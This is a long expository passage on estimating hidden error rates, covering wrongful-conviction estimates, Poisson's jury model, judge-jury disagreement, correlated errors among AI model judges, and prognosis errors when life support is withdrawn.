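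Comparing crimes shows how badly the method can fail. Cassell's *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate?* cites Samuel Gross's calculation of exoneration rates relative to robbery. The rate was 8.5 times as high for rape, 37 times for murder without a death sentence, and 210 times for death sentences. The extra scrutiny of capital cases probably accounts for most of that last gap, since hardly anyone thinks that courts are wrong 210 times as often in capital cases as in robberies.

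### A cause's share of errors is not its risk

Bjerk and Helland suspect that the racial gap for rape comes from eyewitnesses, who may be worse at identifying people of another race. Among people cleared of rape by DNA, mistaken identification contributed to 83% of the Black defendants' convictions and 72% of the white defendants'. For murder, the figures were 23% and 19%. The share of known errors that involve an eyewitness therefore depends heavily on how many of those errors are rape convictions.

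The same caution applies to false confessions. Prosecutors had used confession evidence in 21% of the DNA exonerations in one collection that Cassell cites. That is a share of known errors, so it doesn't measure how many confessions are false or how often a conviction based on a confession is wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 convictions are wrong and 21 of those involve a false confession. If 5,000 of the 10,000 defendants confessed, 0.4% of the convictions with a confession are wrong. If only 500 confessed, 4.2% are. The share can also change while the risk stays the same. If better line-ups prevented 50 of the other errors, false confessions would account for 42% of the remaining ones even though they were no more common.

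Cassell calls a criminal record a significant risk factor for wrongful conviction and notes that 42% of exonerated people whose history was known had a previous felony conviction. But according to a footnote in the same article, so did 43% of people charged with felonies in large urban counties. Those figures alone suggest that a record makes no difference, though the comparison is rough because exonerations are mostly for murder and rape while the 43% covers all felonies. Cassell also quotes a claim that people with a record are exonerated at a rate almost 50% higher, which is the kind of figure needed to show a risk.

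### Building a rate from its parts

In 2007 the law professor Michael Risinger estimated an error rate for a narrow group, people sentenced to death for rape-murder between 1982 and 1989. DNA had cleared 11 of them, or about 2.2%. He assumed that usable DNA existed in 67% of the cases and divided by that share:

2.2% / 0.67 = 3.3%

Risinger considered this a minimum and suggested 5% as a generous maximum. His definition of error is strict, and nobody seriously doubts that the 11 were innocent. But with so few cases, chance alone makes any rate from about 1.6% to 6% plausible. He also warned against applying the figure to other crimes.

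Cassell used it as the starting point for an estimate covering all violent crime today. He subtracted the 3.3% from the 5%, because police would now test the DNA before trial and never charge those defendants. That left 1.7%, which he rounded up to 2%. He then divided by four, because he thought at most a quarter of violent crimes leave any real doubt about who committed them. This gave an error rate of 0.5% for trials.

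The last step was to bring in guilty pleas. Cassell took trials to be 5% of convictions and assumed that they produce 80% of wrongful convictions. In one line, his calculation is:

0.5% × 5% / 0.8 = 0.031%

He halved and doubled this to get a range of 0.016% to 0.062%, which includes the 0.027% that Justice Scalia had quoted.

Cassell's best argument is that a rate taken from murders by strangers would greatly exaggerate the danger of mistaken identity in many other violent crimes. Aggravated assaults make up about three-quarters of arrests for violent crime, and many begin as fights between people who know each other. In one study, police already had a named suspect in 75% of assault cases. When a man admits stabbing his neighbour and pleads self-defence, the court can't convict the wrong person. It could still be wrong about the self-defence, but Cassell doesn't count such errors, and neither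 do many researchers on wrongful conviction.

In *Where Have All the Innocents Gone?*, George Thomas, another law professor, objected to nearly every step of Cassell's estimate. He thought aggravated assault shouldn't dominate the estimate when assaults account for only 4% of exonerations. He also saw no reason to think convictions for murders by acquaintances are less likely to be wrong, since a murder victim can't name the killer either way. Nobody has measured how far reforms have reduced errors, and most cases still have no DNA to test. Thomas considered Cassell's adjustments "numbers plucked from the air", and thought the same of the 5% trial error rate that Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan used in an earlier calculation.

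Cassell replied that assaults deserve the most weight because they are by far the most common violent crime. He is right, because a general rate should weight each crime by how often people are convicted of it, whereas the 4% partly reflects how rarely anyone investigates old assault convictions. He also argued that killings by acquaintances are less likely to involve the conditions that lead to wrongful convictions, and many are manslaughter cases. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the right reduction is three-quarters.

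Thomas's argument about DNA is stronger than Cassell's. DNA testing would have prevented the errors that Risinger counted because rape-murderers usually leave DNA, but it doesn't help when a robbery victim picks the wrong man from a line-up. Cassell subtracts the errors that testing can prevent in rape-murders, then applies the remaining error rate to crimes where DNA seldom helps.

The guilty pleas are a larger problem, though Thomas largely accepts that innocent people rarely plead guilty. Cassell's figure of 80% for the share of wrongful convictions that come from trials is based on the National Registry of Exonerations, where 17% of exonerated people had pleaded guilty. He raised that 17% to 20% in case wrongful guilty pleas were harder to find, but if they are much harder to find, the adjustment is far too small. With his other numbers unchanged, the overall rate of wrongful conviction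 would be 0.125% if trials produced only 20% of wrongful convictions, and 0.5% if pleas were wrong as often as trial verdicts.

The known share can change quickly. It was about 7.5% in 2010, and part of the later increase came from 133 people in Houston who had pleaded guilty to minor drug charges before laboratory tests found no illegal drugs. Cassell points out that many of them had tried to buy drugs and been cheated, so they were guilty of an attempt. Even so, the tests showed that the charges were wrong. A guilty plea normally ends all checking, and for most other crimes no test is done afterward.

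### Counting claims of innocence in North Carolina

Thomas preferred to start from claims made by real prisoners. North Carolina's Innocence Inquiry Commission is a state agency that investigates claims from people convicted of felonies. From 2007 through 2016 it closed 1,946 claims, and ten people were exonerated through the process. About 160,000 people convicted of felonies were in the state's prisons at some point in those years.

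About 1,500 of the claims asserted complete innocence. To estimate how many were true, Thomas turned to two innocence organisations. At the Innocence Project in New York, DNA tests confirmed guilt in 50% of cases and exonerated 33%, with the rest inconclusive. Leaving out the inconclusive cases, about 60% were guilty. The director of the Ohio Innocence Project offered a rough estimate that works out at 90%. Thomas took the average and assumed that 75% of North Carolina's claimants were guilty, which left 375 innocent ones. He then assumed that 90% of innocent prisoners file a claim:

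375 / 0.9 = 417

417 / 160,000 = 0.26%

His final range was 0.125% to 0.5%. Cassell welcomed the method but thought the result was too high. He thought the Ohio figure was a better guide, because North Carolina accepts claims that no DNA test can check and does little to deter false ones. He also removed most of the people who never returned the Commission's questionnaire. That reduced the number of innocent prisoners to 147. Finally, he divided by 320,000 instead of 160,000, since people who received no prison sentence can also apply, and got 0.045%.

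Thomas's denominator is better. He checked 26 North Carolina exonerations and found only two people who had first claimed innocence while out of prison, and both had already served years. People who were never imprisoned can't collect the state's compensation and have little reason to go through a long application. Counting them as if they would apply lowers the estimated rate without any evidence that they are innocent less often. Dividing Cassell's 147 by Thomas's 160,000 gives 0.09%.

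Thomas and Cassell both assume that 90% of innocent prisoners file, which is the weakest number in their estimates. Thomas originally assumed half, but Cassell persuaded him to raise the figure by pointing to the prospect of release and up to $750,000 in compensation. However, the application is 22 pages long and the Commission requires credible new evidence, which an innocent man convicted on a stranger's testimony may not have. If only 20% of innocent prisoners filed, Thomas's 375 would imply a rate of 1.2%.

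The Pennsylvania survey also casts doubt on the 90% filing rate. Even if all 1,500 North Carolina claims were true, that rate would put the share of innocent prisoners at only about 1%. If the two states are similar, at least five-sixths of Pennsylvania's estimated 6% would have to be either guilty, or innocent in a way the Commission doesn't recognise. That is possible, but it would mean that prisoners often lied on an anonymous form, with nothing to gain. It seems at least as likely that many innocent people never apply.

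### Why the estimates are so far apart

The table lists the main estimates from lowest to highest. "Too low" and "too high" refer to the population in the second column.

| Estimate | Population | What counts as an error | Method | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marquis: 0.027% | US felony convictions, 1989–2003 | Official exoneration | Known cases, multiplied by a guess | Too low |
| Cassell: 0.031% | US violent crime convictions, about 2018 | Innocent of the act | Combined component rates | Probably too low, because errors in guilty pleas are hard to find |
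| Cassell: 0.045% | North Carolina felony convictions, 2007–2016 | Innocent of the act | Innocence claims, discounted | Probably too low |
| Thomas: 0.26% | North Carolina felony prisoners, 2007–2016 | Innocent of the act | Innocence claims, discounted | Too low if many innocent people don't file |
| Risinger: 3.3% | Death sentences for rape-murder, 1982–1989 | DNA exoneration | Exonerations divided by cases with usable DNA | Too low if some innocent people were never tested |
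| Gross and colleagues: 4.1% | US death sentences, 1973–2004 | Official exoneration | Survival analysis | Probably too low |
| Loeffler and colleagues: 6% | People entering Pennsylvania prisons | Prisoner's own account | Anonymous survey | Probably too high |
| Walsh and colleagues: 11.6% | Virginia sexual assault convictions, 1973–1987 | DNA result supporting innocence | Retested evidence, weighted | Probably too high |

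The highest figure is more than 400 times the lowest, but some of these estimates are compatible. Thomas shows how his own could fit with Risinger's. If 94% of convictions come from guilty pleas and only 0.05% of those are wrong, an overall error rate of 0.26% is consistent with a rate of about 3.4% at trial. Capital cases go to trial far more often than other cases. The 0.05% is an assumption, so this doesn't prove that the estimates agree, but it shows that a low general rate is no evidence against a high one for capital trials.

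Thomas and Loeffler both studied state prisoners convicted of all sorts of crimes, yet Loeffler's estimate is 23 times Thomas's, so differences in population can't explain everything. Most of that gap comes from how they treated claims of innocence. Loeffler's team accepted most of the claims prisoners made anonymously, while Thomas rejected three-quarters of those made formally and assumed that few innocent people had kept quiet. For ordinary prisoners, the evidence leaves the rate uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

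Anyone using one of these figures has to choose a reference class. A man convicted of robbery at trial because a stranger picked him out of a line-up belongs to several: convicted felons, violent offenders, people convicted at trial, and people identified by a stranger. The broad classes have the most data, but they include many people who pleaded guilty or whose identity was never in doubt. The narrowest class resembles his case most closely, but nobody has measured its error rate. Using Cassell's 0.031% for him would be a mistake even if it were correct for violent crime as a whole, because Cassell reached it by arguing that most violent crimes are nothing like this one.

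## Can disagreement between judges reveal errors when the truth is unknown?

When two people judge the same case and reach opposite verdicts, one of them is wrong, even if nobody ever learns which. Disagreements can therefore reveal something about error rates in cases where no DNA survives and no court has cleared anyone. The mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson used this idea in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837) to estimate how many convictions by French juries were wrong.

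### Poisson's juries

From 1825 to 1830, a French jury could convict with seven of its 12 votes, and juries convicted 61% of the accused. The law required eight votes from 1831, and the rate fell to 54%. Poisson inferred that about 7% of the accused had been convicted by seven votes to five before the change, and court records of those verdicts gave almost the same figure.

Narrow verdicts are informative because they would be rare if jurors seldom made mistakes. Poisson's model has two unknowns: k, the share of the accused who are guilty, and u, the chance that a juror votes correctly. It assumes that jurors make their mistakes independently. A jury then convicts a guilty person by seven to five when seven jurors are right, and an innocent person when seven are wrong:

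share convicted 7–5 = 792 × [k × u⁷(1−u)⁵ + (1−k) × u⁵(1−u)⁷]

There are 792 ways to choose the seven jurors. A similar formula gives the share convicted by seven votes or more, so there are two equations for two unknowns.

| | Crimes against persons | Crimes against property |
|---|---|---|
| Accused convicted by seven or more votes | 47.8% | 65.6% |
| Accused convicted by exactly seven | 11.5% | 5.2% |
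| Estimated chance that a juror is right (u) | 67.9% | 77.7% |
| Estimated share of the accused who are guilty (k) | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Wrong convictions, among those by eight or more votes | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Wrong convictions, among those by exactly seven | 16% | 4% |
| Wrong acquittals, under the eight-vote rule | 28% | 18% |

Poisson made a mistake when he turned these rates into numbers of people. He estimated that about 49 of the roughly 28,000 people convicted by eight or more votes from 1825 to 1831 should not have been convicted, but his own rates imply about 155. He multiplied the number of convicts by the share of all the accused who were wrongly convicted, instead of the share of convicts who were wrongly convicted.

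He used "guilty" to mean "convictable", that is, the evidence was strong enough to justify a conviction in the eyes of the citizens from whom the court drew its jurors. He thought few of the wrongly convicted were really innocent, so he treated his figures as upper limits on the number of innocent people convicted. But they aren't necessarily upper limits, because an innocent defendant can also be convictable. If a lying witness would have convinced the whole pool of jurors, for example, the wrongful conviction counts as correct.

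Poisson had one check on the model. From 1826 to 1830, professional judges reviewed 1,911 of the seven-to-five convictions and sided with the minority in 314. Assuming judges were as accurate as jurors, the model predicts about 282. The match is fairly close, but it can't show that either group was right about the facts.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, since jurors hear the same evidence and talk to each other. By Poisson's figures, 12 independent jurors would be unanimous in only about 3% of cases. English juries had to be unanimous and still reached verdicts, presumably because some jurors gave in to the others.

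### Two judges and no answer key

The simplest case has two judges who each get 10% of cases wrong, independently of each other. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. Someone who knows only the 18% can work backwards to the error rate e:

2e(1−e) = 0.18, so e = 10% or 90%

Two judges who are each wrong 90% of the time agree exactly as often as two who are each wrong 10% of the time, and collecting more cases would not help to tell the pairs apart. Choosing the 10% figure requires an outside assumption, usually that the judges are right more often than not.

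Poisson faced the same choice. For property crimes, his equations also hold if jurors were right only 22.3% of the time, in which case almost everyone they convicted was innocent. He rejected this answer for ordinary courts because he thought it unreasonable to suppose that they usually judged against common sense. But he thought it could be right for the political tribunals of the French Revolution.

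The calculation also assumes that both judges are equally accurate, but this assumption matters less. If one judge never erred and the other erred in 18% of cases, they would still disagree in 18%, and their average error rate would be 9%.

Shared mistakes do far more damage. Suppose that each judge is still wrong in 10% of cases, but that they are wrong together in 5%, instead of the 1% expected from independent judges. Each is then wrong alone in another 5%, so they disagree in only 10%:

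2e(1−e) = 0.10, so e ≈ 5.3%

The estimate misses nearly half of the errors. As with capture–recapture, it misses the cases that every judge gets wrong. If the judges always made their errors on the same cases, they would never disagree, and the estimate would be zero.

For any yes-or-no question, the following holds whether or not the judges are independent:

average error rate = half the disagreement rate + share of cases in which both are wrong

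Here both terms are 5%. The verdicts show only the disagreement rate, so half of it is a safe minimum for the average error rate. Assuming the judges err independently means guessing the other term, the rate at which both are wrong, and in this example the guess is 0.3% instead of 5%.

### Trials in which the judge also gave a verdict

The National Center for State Courts asked judges in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and Maricopa County, Arizona, how they would have decided cases that a jury had heard. In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, Spencer (2007) analysed 290 of these trials from 2000 and 2001 in which the jury reached a verdict.

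| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Judge would have convicted | 17.6% | 64.1% |

The judge and jury agreed in 77% of cases. Given how often each convicted, chance alone would produce 62% agreement. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, by Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues, found about the same agreement rate in these data as Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel had found in trials of the 1950s.

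Spencer applied the reasoning from the two-judge example to the 23% disagreement rate and estimated that juries were right in at most 87% of cases. This is a maximum if judges are on average at least as accurate as juries, and if their errors are either independent or tend to coincide. Both conditions are plausible, because judges have more experience and sometimes see evidence that the jury doesn't, and a witness who misleads the jury may well mislead the judge too. If only the first condition holds, the juries' error rate is still at least half the disagreement rate, or 11.6%.

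Most of these errors could be wrongful acquittals. To separate wrongful acquittals from wrongful convictions, Spencer fitted a more detailed model that also used judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence. He estimated that juries convicted 25% of innocent defendants and acquitted 14% of guilty ones, and that 10% of convictions were wrong, with a standard error of three percentage points for that last figure. Judges would have convicted 37% of the innocent and acquitted 2% of the guilty.

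The 10% estimate is less certain than its standard error suggests. In another version of the model, the ratings of the evidence carried no information about guilt beyond the verdicts, and the estimated share of convictions that were wrong was only 1%. Spencer reasonably rejected this version because it fitted the data significantly worse, though one of his measures slightly favoured it. His preferred model also leaves out false evidence that misleads both judge and jury, and it may classify a guilty defendant as innocent if both would acquit because the proof was weak.

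The 290 trials also don't represent American courts. The Center picked Los Angeles and Washington because their juries often failed to reach a verdict. Spencer warned against applying his estimates to any other cases and thought they justified only more studies.

### Three or more judges

Spencer's detailed model is a latent class model, in which the truth is a hidden category and the analyst estimates each judge's accuracy from the pattern of votes. The standard version assumes conditional independence, which means that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, either among guilty defendants or among innocent ones.

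With three judges, it is possible to work out who is more accurate. Suppose that A and B disagree in 14% of cases, A and C in 23%, and B and C in 26%. If each judge is equally likely to be wrong about guilty and innocent defendants, every pair satisfies:

(1 − 2 × first error rate) × (1 − 2 × second error rate) = 1 − 2 × disagreement rate

The right-hand sides are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third isolates A's error rate:

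(1 − 2e)² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so e = 5% or 95%

If A is usually right, the error rates are 5% for A, 10% for B and 20% for C.

Judges may convict the innocent more or less often than they acquit the guilty, so the general model gives each judge two error rates. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) sets out this model for three medical tests. With three judges, it has seven unknowns: six error rates and the share of defendants who are guilty. Three yes-or-no votes can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. That is just enough to find the error rates, but not to also test whether the judges are independent.

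Two judges provide only three numbers from which to estimate five unknowns. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two judges can be enough if they judge two groups of cases with different shares of guilty people and each judge's error rates are the same in both groups. This gives six numbers for six unknowns. Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair applied this method to burglary and car-theft trials from the Kalven–Zeisel survey, assuming that judges and juries each had the same error rates for both crimes.

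Researchers can check the method on cases where the truth is known. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies it to two computer classifiers and two groups of tumour cases. In one group, the estimated share of positive cases was 81.9% and the true share was 63.5%. In the other, the estimate was 3.5% and the true share was 12.2%. Both classifiers had learned from the same data, so shared mistakes may partly explain these errors.

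Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for larger panels in 1979. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote on each case, and estimates each judge's error rates against them. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. If most of the panel shares a mistake, however, the method will underestimate those judges' error rates and overestimate those of a lone dissenter who is right.

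### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

Researchers can measure shared mistakes among AI models by giving many models the same questions with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge the logical relationship between the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs. The majority answer of 100 people counted as the truth. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on about 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The Dawid–Skene method got 70.7% of answers correct, slightly below the 72.0% for a simple majority vote.

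A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models with the same average correlation of 0.391 would never make the panel worth more than about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with the human majority wasn't always clearly wrong. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes.

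The problem persists with better models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from different companies on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong in 8% of cases and their errors coincide that often, they are both wrong in 4.9% of cases and disagree in 6.1%. The two-judge formula would then give an error rate of 3.2%, less than half the true rate.

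In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded others, it inflated the scores of models weaker than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct.

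Some of this agreement may come from the questions. On a test of Colombian law, models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that raw agreement depends partly on how tempting a wrong option is. If a question misleads all the models, replacing one with another won't help, and their agreement is no stronger as evidence.

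People also share mistakes, though apparently fewer than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent ones.

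Combining different kinds of reviewer helps more than adding similar ones. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, openly available models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel from 1.9 effective votes to 3.8. The larger panel was still less accurate than the best three models alone (91.5% versus 93.3%). For estimating an error rate, though, a mediocre reviewer can be more useful than an excellent one if its mistakes differ from those of the other reviewers. A latent class model can allow for a reviewer's poor accuracy, but it can't recover errors that every reviewer missed.

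## What if the decision destroys the evidence that it was wrong?

Reviewers can reconsider a verdict years later because the case file survives, but when doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, he dies and nobody can observe whether he would have woken. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes an imagined patient, Hans, whose heart stops when he is 62. Doctors restart it, but he stays in a coma and their tests point to severe brain damage. His family agrees to end treatment. That may well be reasonable, but if the prognosis was mistaken, nobody can learn from the mistake.

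Such decisions are common. In the United States, doctors withdraw life support from 40–80% of patients who are comatose after cardiac arrest, according to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*. *Burying our mistakes* attributes up to 70% of deaths after acute brain injury to doctors withholding or withdrawing treatment.

An error here means that doctors predicted no recovery for a patient who would have recovered with continued treatment. A family may also stop treatment knowing that the patient has some chance of recovery, because the patient would not have wanted to live with a severe disability. The family made no error of fact, even if the patient would have woken.

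### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Computer scientists use the term "selective labels" for data in which the decision determines whether anyone observes the true outcome of a case. (A label is the recorded outcome from which a predictive model learns.) The problem is worse than the verification bias in autopsy studies, because a pathologist could have examined any of the unexamined bodies, but no examination can show what another month of treatment would have done. Similarly, nobody can observe how an AI system would have behaved if its developer had not shut it down.

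Suppose doctors predict that 100 patients will never recover. They withdraw support from 90, who die, and one of the other ten recovers. The prediction for that patient was wrong, and anywhere from none to all of the 90 untested predictions could have been wrong too. The share of false predictions is therefore between 1% and 91%.

The ten patients who stayed on support suggest an error rate of 10%, but only if they resembled the other 90. They may have, if their families insisted on treatment for religious reasons. But if the families had noticed a hand moving, the ten probably had better prospects than the rest, and 10% is too high.

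The hospital's records would show that 99 of the 100 patients with a hopeless prognosis died or never recovered, so the doctors seem to have been right 99% of the time. The records would be the same even if 60 of the 90 patients whose support was withdrawn would have woken with continued care. If the doctors had withdrawn support from all 100, they would appear to have made no mistakes.

This kind of self-fulfilling prediction can make a worthless test look useful. In the next invented example, 30% of patients with a certain sign on a brain scan would recover with treatment, and so would 30% of patients without it, but doctors believe the sign predicts a poor outcome.

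| | With the sign | Without the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Would recover if treated | 30 | 30 |
| Support withdrawn | 90 | 0 |
| Seen to recover | 3 | 30 |

A researcher would find that 97% of patients with the sign did badly, compared with 70% of those without it. Only three of the 33 patients who recovered had the sign (9%), although the true figure is 30 of 60 (50%). The results would encourage other hospitals to withdraw support when they see the sign, and their records would then appear to confirm that it predicts a bad outcome.

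### Hospitals that rarely withdraw support

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by studying places where doctors keep treating patients whatever the tests show. In a Korean registry of 1,373 people resuscitated after cardiac arrest between 2015 and 2018, doctors withdrew life support from only 12. Youn, Park and colleagues used this registry to test a European guideline in *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* (2022). Under the guideline, doctors judge a poor outcome likely if a patient is still unconscious after three days and has at least two of six bad signs, such as absent eye reflexes, a nearly flat brain-wave recording, or a high blood level of a protein that damaged nerve cells release.

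Of the 660 patients who were unconscious on the fourth day, 108 (16.4%) were living independently six months later. None of those 108 had met the guideline's two-sign rule. The rule flagged about 320 patients, all of whom died or were left with severe disability or in a coma. This suggests that doctors who follow the rule seldom give up on someone who would have recovered well, although the 95% interval still allows for it to flag up to 3.4% of such people.

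Single signs were less reliable. Of the 99 patients who recovered well and had an early brain scan, nine had swelling on it, a false-positive rate of 9.1%. A family deciding whether to trust the scan needs to know how often a pessimistic prediction is wrong. Nine of the 174 patients with swelling recovered well, so the prediction was wrong for 5.2% of them.

The rule also did not flag about 340 patients, and nearly a third of them recovered well. A doctor who withdraws support from patients in this group could make many errors without affecting any record of accuracy.

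The Korean registry has weaknesses. Doctors knew the test results and may have treated patients with bad results less intensively, even without withdrawing support. They also chose which tests to run, and only 150 of the 660 patients had the one that checks whether signals from a nerve in the arm reach the brain. And 256 patients died before the fourth day, so the study can't be used to test earlier predictions.

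Even in Korea, the way researchers classify patients can introduce the bias. *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors* (Kim, Oh and Lim, 2026) followed 213 patients at a Seoul hospital who were still comatose after 72 hours. Twenty of them (9.4%) later woke, half of them more than 4.4 days after resuscitation, and 14 of the 19 with six-month follow-up had a good outcome. But the study counted patients who died or lost life support before anyone could assess their recovery as people who would not have woken, so 9.4% is a minimum for the share who could have woken.

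Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar evidence in Germany, where doctors do withdraw support, in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*. They followed 101 patients who had stayed comatose for at least three days, and 33 had a good outcome after a year. One of the 33 had shown two bad signs in the first week, but both had disappeared by the second. Sixteen patients had two or more bad signs in their latest results within 14 days, and none of them had a good outcome.

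Goetze and colleagues formed this group by excluding 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn support within four weeks. This keeps deaths caused by withdrawal out of the results, but it also leaves out the patients whose outcome with continued treatment is in question. The researchers argue that few of the 39 would have recovered, because their test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly on continued treatment. A statistical model fitted to the other patients estimated at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome for 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data.

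This is reassuring, but the two groups differed most on the nerve-signal test, where the evidence was thinnest. Among patients who had the test, 48% of those excluded had no response in the brain, compared with only three of the 61 who stayed in the study. The researchers left the test out of their model. Almost no patients with this result remained on support long enough to show what it meant.

### Matching patients with others who stayed on support

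Where doctors routinely withdraw life support, researchers can compare each patient who died after withdrawal with a similar patient whose treatment continued. They usually match patients on a propensity score, the estimated chance that doctors would withdraw support from someone of that age, medical history and condition. If two patients both have a score of 40% but only one lost support, the other's outcome serves as an estimate of what would have happened to the first had treatment continued.

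Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this method across countries in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*. They took 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest because they expected severe brain damage. They then looked for matching patients in the Korean registry and in an Italian study whose hospitals did not withdraw support.

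| Outcome after six months among matched patients kept on support | Korea | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more bad signs: living independently | 0 of 133 | 0 of 69 |
| Two or more bad signs: alive with severe disability | 20 of 133 (15%) | 17 of 69 (25%) |
| Any number of bad signs: living independently | 55 of 298 (18%) | 43 of 166 (26%) |

The first row again supports the two-sign rule. But 194 of the 497 patients who were taken off life support had not met that rule, and matched patients with one bad sign or none often recovered. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that up to 18% of this uncertain group, or about 35 people (7% of the 497), might have survived in good condition.

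Matching can account only for what the researchers recorded. If a doctor noticed something discouraging that the score leaves out, the patient who lost support was sicker than his match and 18% is too high. The estimate could also be too low. Doctors in the trials had typically run four of the guideline's tests and Korean doctors only two, so some Korean patients with one bad sign may have had another that nobody looked for. The researchers also found Korean matches for only 60% of the patients and Italian matches for 33%.

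A comparison of whole cohorts, rather than only the people who lost support, could easily fail to detect recoveries lost to withdrawal. After matching, 31% to 32% of patients recovered well both where doctors could withdraw support and where they did not. These similar rates seem to be evidence against many lost recoveries, which should have lowered the rate where withdrawal was possible. However, 35 lost recoveries among the 2,768 eligible trial patients would lower that rate by only 1.3 percentage points.

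Head injuries are harder to assess, because doctors have no equivalent of the two-sign rule. *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) used data from TRACK-TBI, a study of traumatic brain injury at 18 American trauma centres. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 90 patients, more than 30% of them within three days of the injury. The researchers matched 80 of the 90 to patients who stayed on support. Among the patients who stayed on support, the researchers could follow 56 to the six-month mark, by which time 31 had died.

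More than 30% of the survivors regained at least partial independence. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking life-support decisions* (2024) put the figure at more than 40%. Both percentages leave out the patients who died despite continued treatment. If 30% to 40% of the 25 survivors became at least partly independent, that is eight to ten of the 56 patients, or 14% to 18%. This lower range is a better guide to the share of predictions that were wrong, though a few patients more or fewer would change it noticeably.

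The match was also weakest for the patients with the worst prospects. Most people kept on support had low propensity scores, and the oldest and most severely injured patients taken off support had no counterpart among them. Among the matched patients with the highest scores, nobody regained independence by six months, but two did by a year.

Short follow-up is misleading when patients recover late. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) describes a study at the Pittsburgh hospital group that followed patients for two years. More than a third of those who were fully dependent at three months had regained at least partial independence by then. UPMC also announced that more than one in three critically ill patients could have become partly independent if doctors had not withdrawn care. The three-month result can't support that claim by itself, since it excludes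 everyone who died in the first three months. But it does show that a study ending at six months will count some patients as permanent failures while they are still improving.

### Asking experts what would have happened

If no suitable match exists, researchers can ask specialists to judge each patient's chances. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* for patients who arrived comatose at a Pittsburgh hospital between 2010 and 2022. Of 2,391 patients, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 were declared brain-dead or left hospital unresponsive. The other 1,431 died with their potential for recovery unknown, 867 after withdrawal of life support and 564 when their organs failed or their hearts stopped again. The recovery rate would be 26% if none of the 1,431 could have recovered and 86% if all of them could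 have, a range that Elmer and colleagues considered too wide to be useful.

They recruited 38 experts from several countries. Groups of three or four reviewed each case by video, using the original scans and brain-wave recordings. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. The experts spent more than 1,000 hours on the work in total.

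In 913 cases (63.8%), at least one expert put the patient's chance of surviving and regaining consciousness at 1% or more. That percentage is not an error rate, because 99 in 100 patients with a 1% chance will die or stay unconscious. The threshold is also easy to meet when only one of three or four experts has to give that estimate. All the experts put the chance at 1% or more in only 227 cases, and at 10% or more in only 18.

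The published counts allow a rough conversion into expected recoveries. Take the most optimistic expert in each case:

| Highest estimate in the case | Cases | Expected recoveries, low | Expected recoveries, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 518 | 0 | 5 |
| 1% to 5% | 470 | 5 | 24 |
| 5% to 10% | 240 | 12 | 24 |
| 10% or more | 203 | 20 | 51 |
| Total | 1,431 | 37 | 103 |

The low column uses the bottom of each range. The high column uses the top, except for the last group, where it assumes an average of 25%. The totals come to 2.6% and 7.2% of the 1,431 patients. If the optimists were right, doctors lost several dozen people who would have woken, far fewer than 913. The typical expert was more pessimistic, with a median estimate below 1%.

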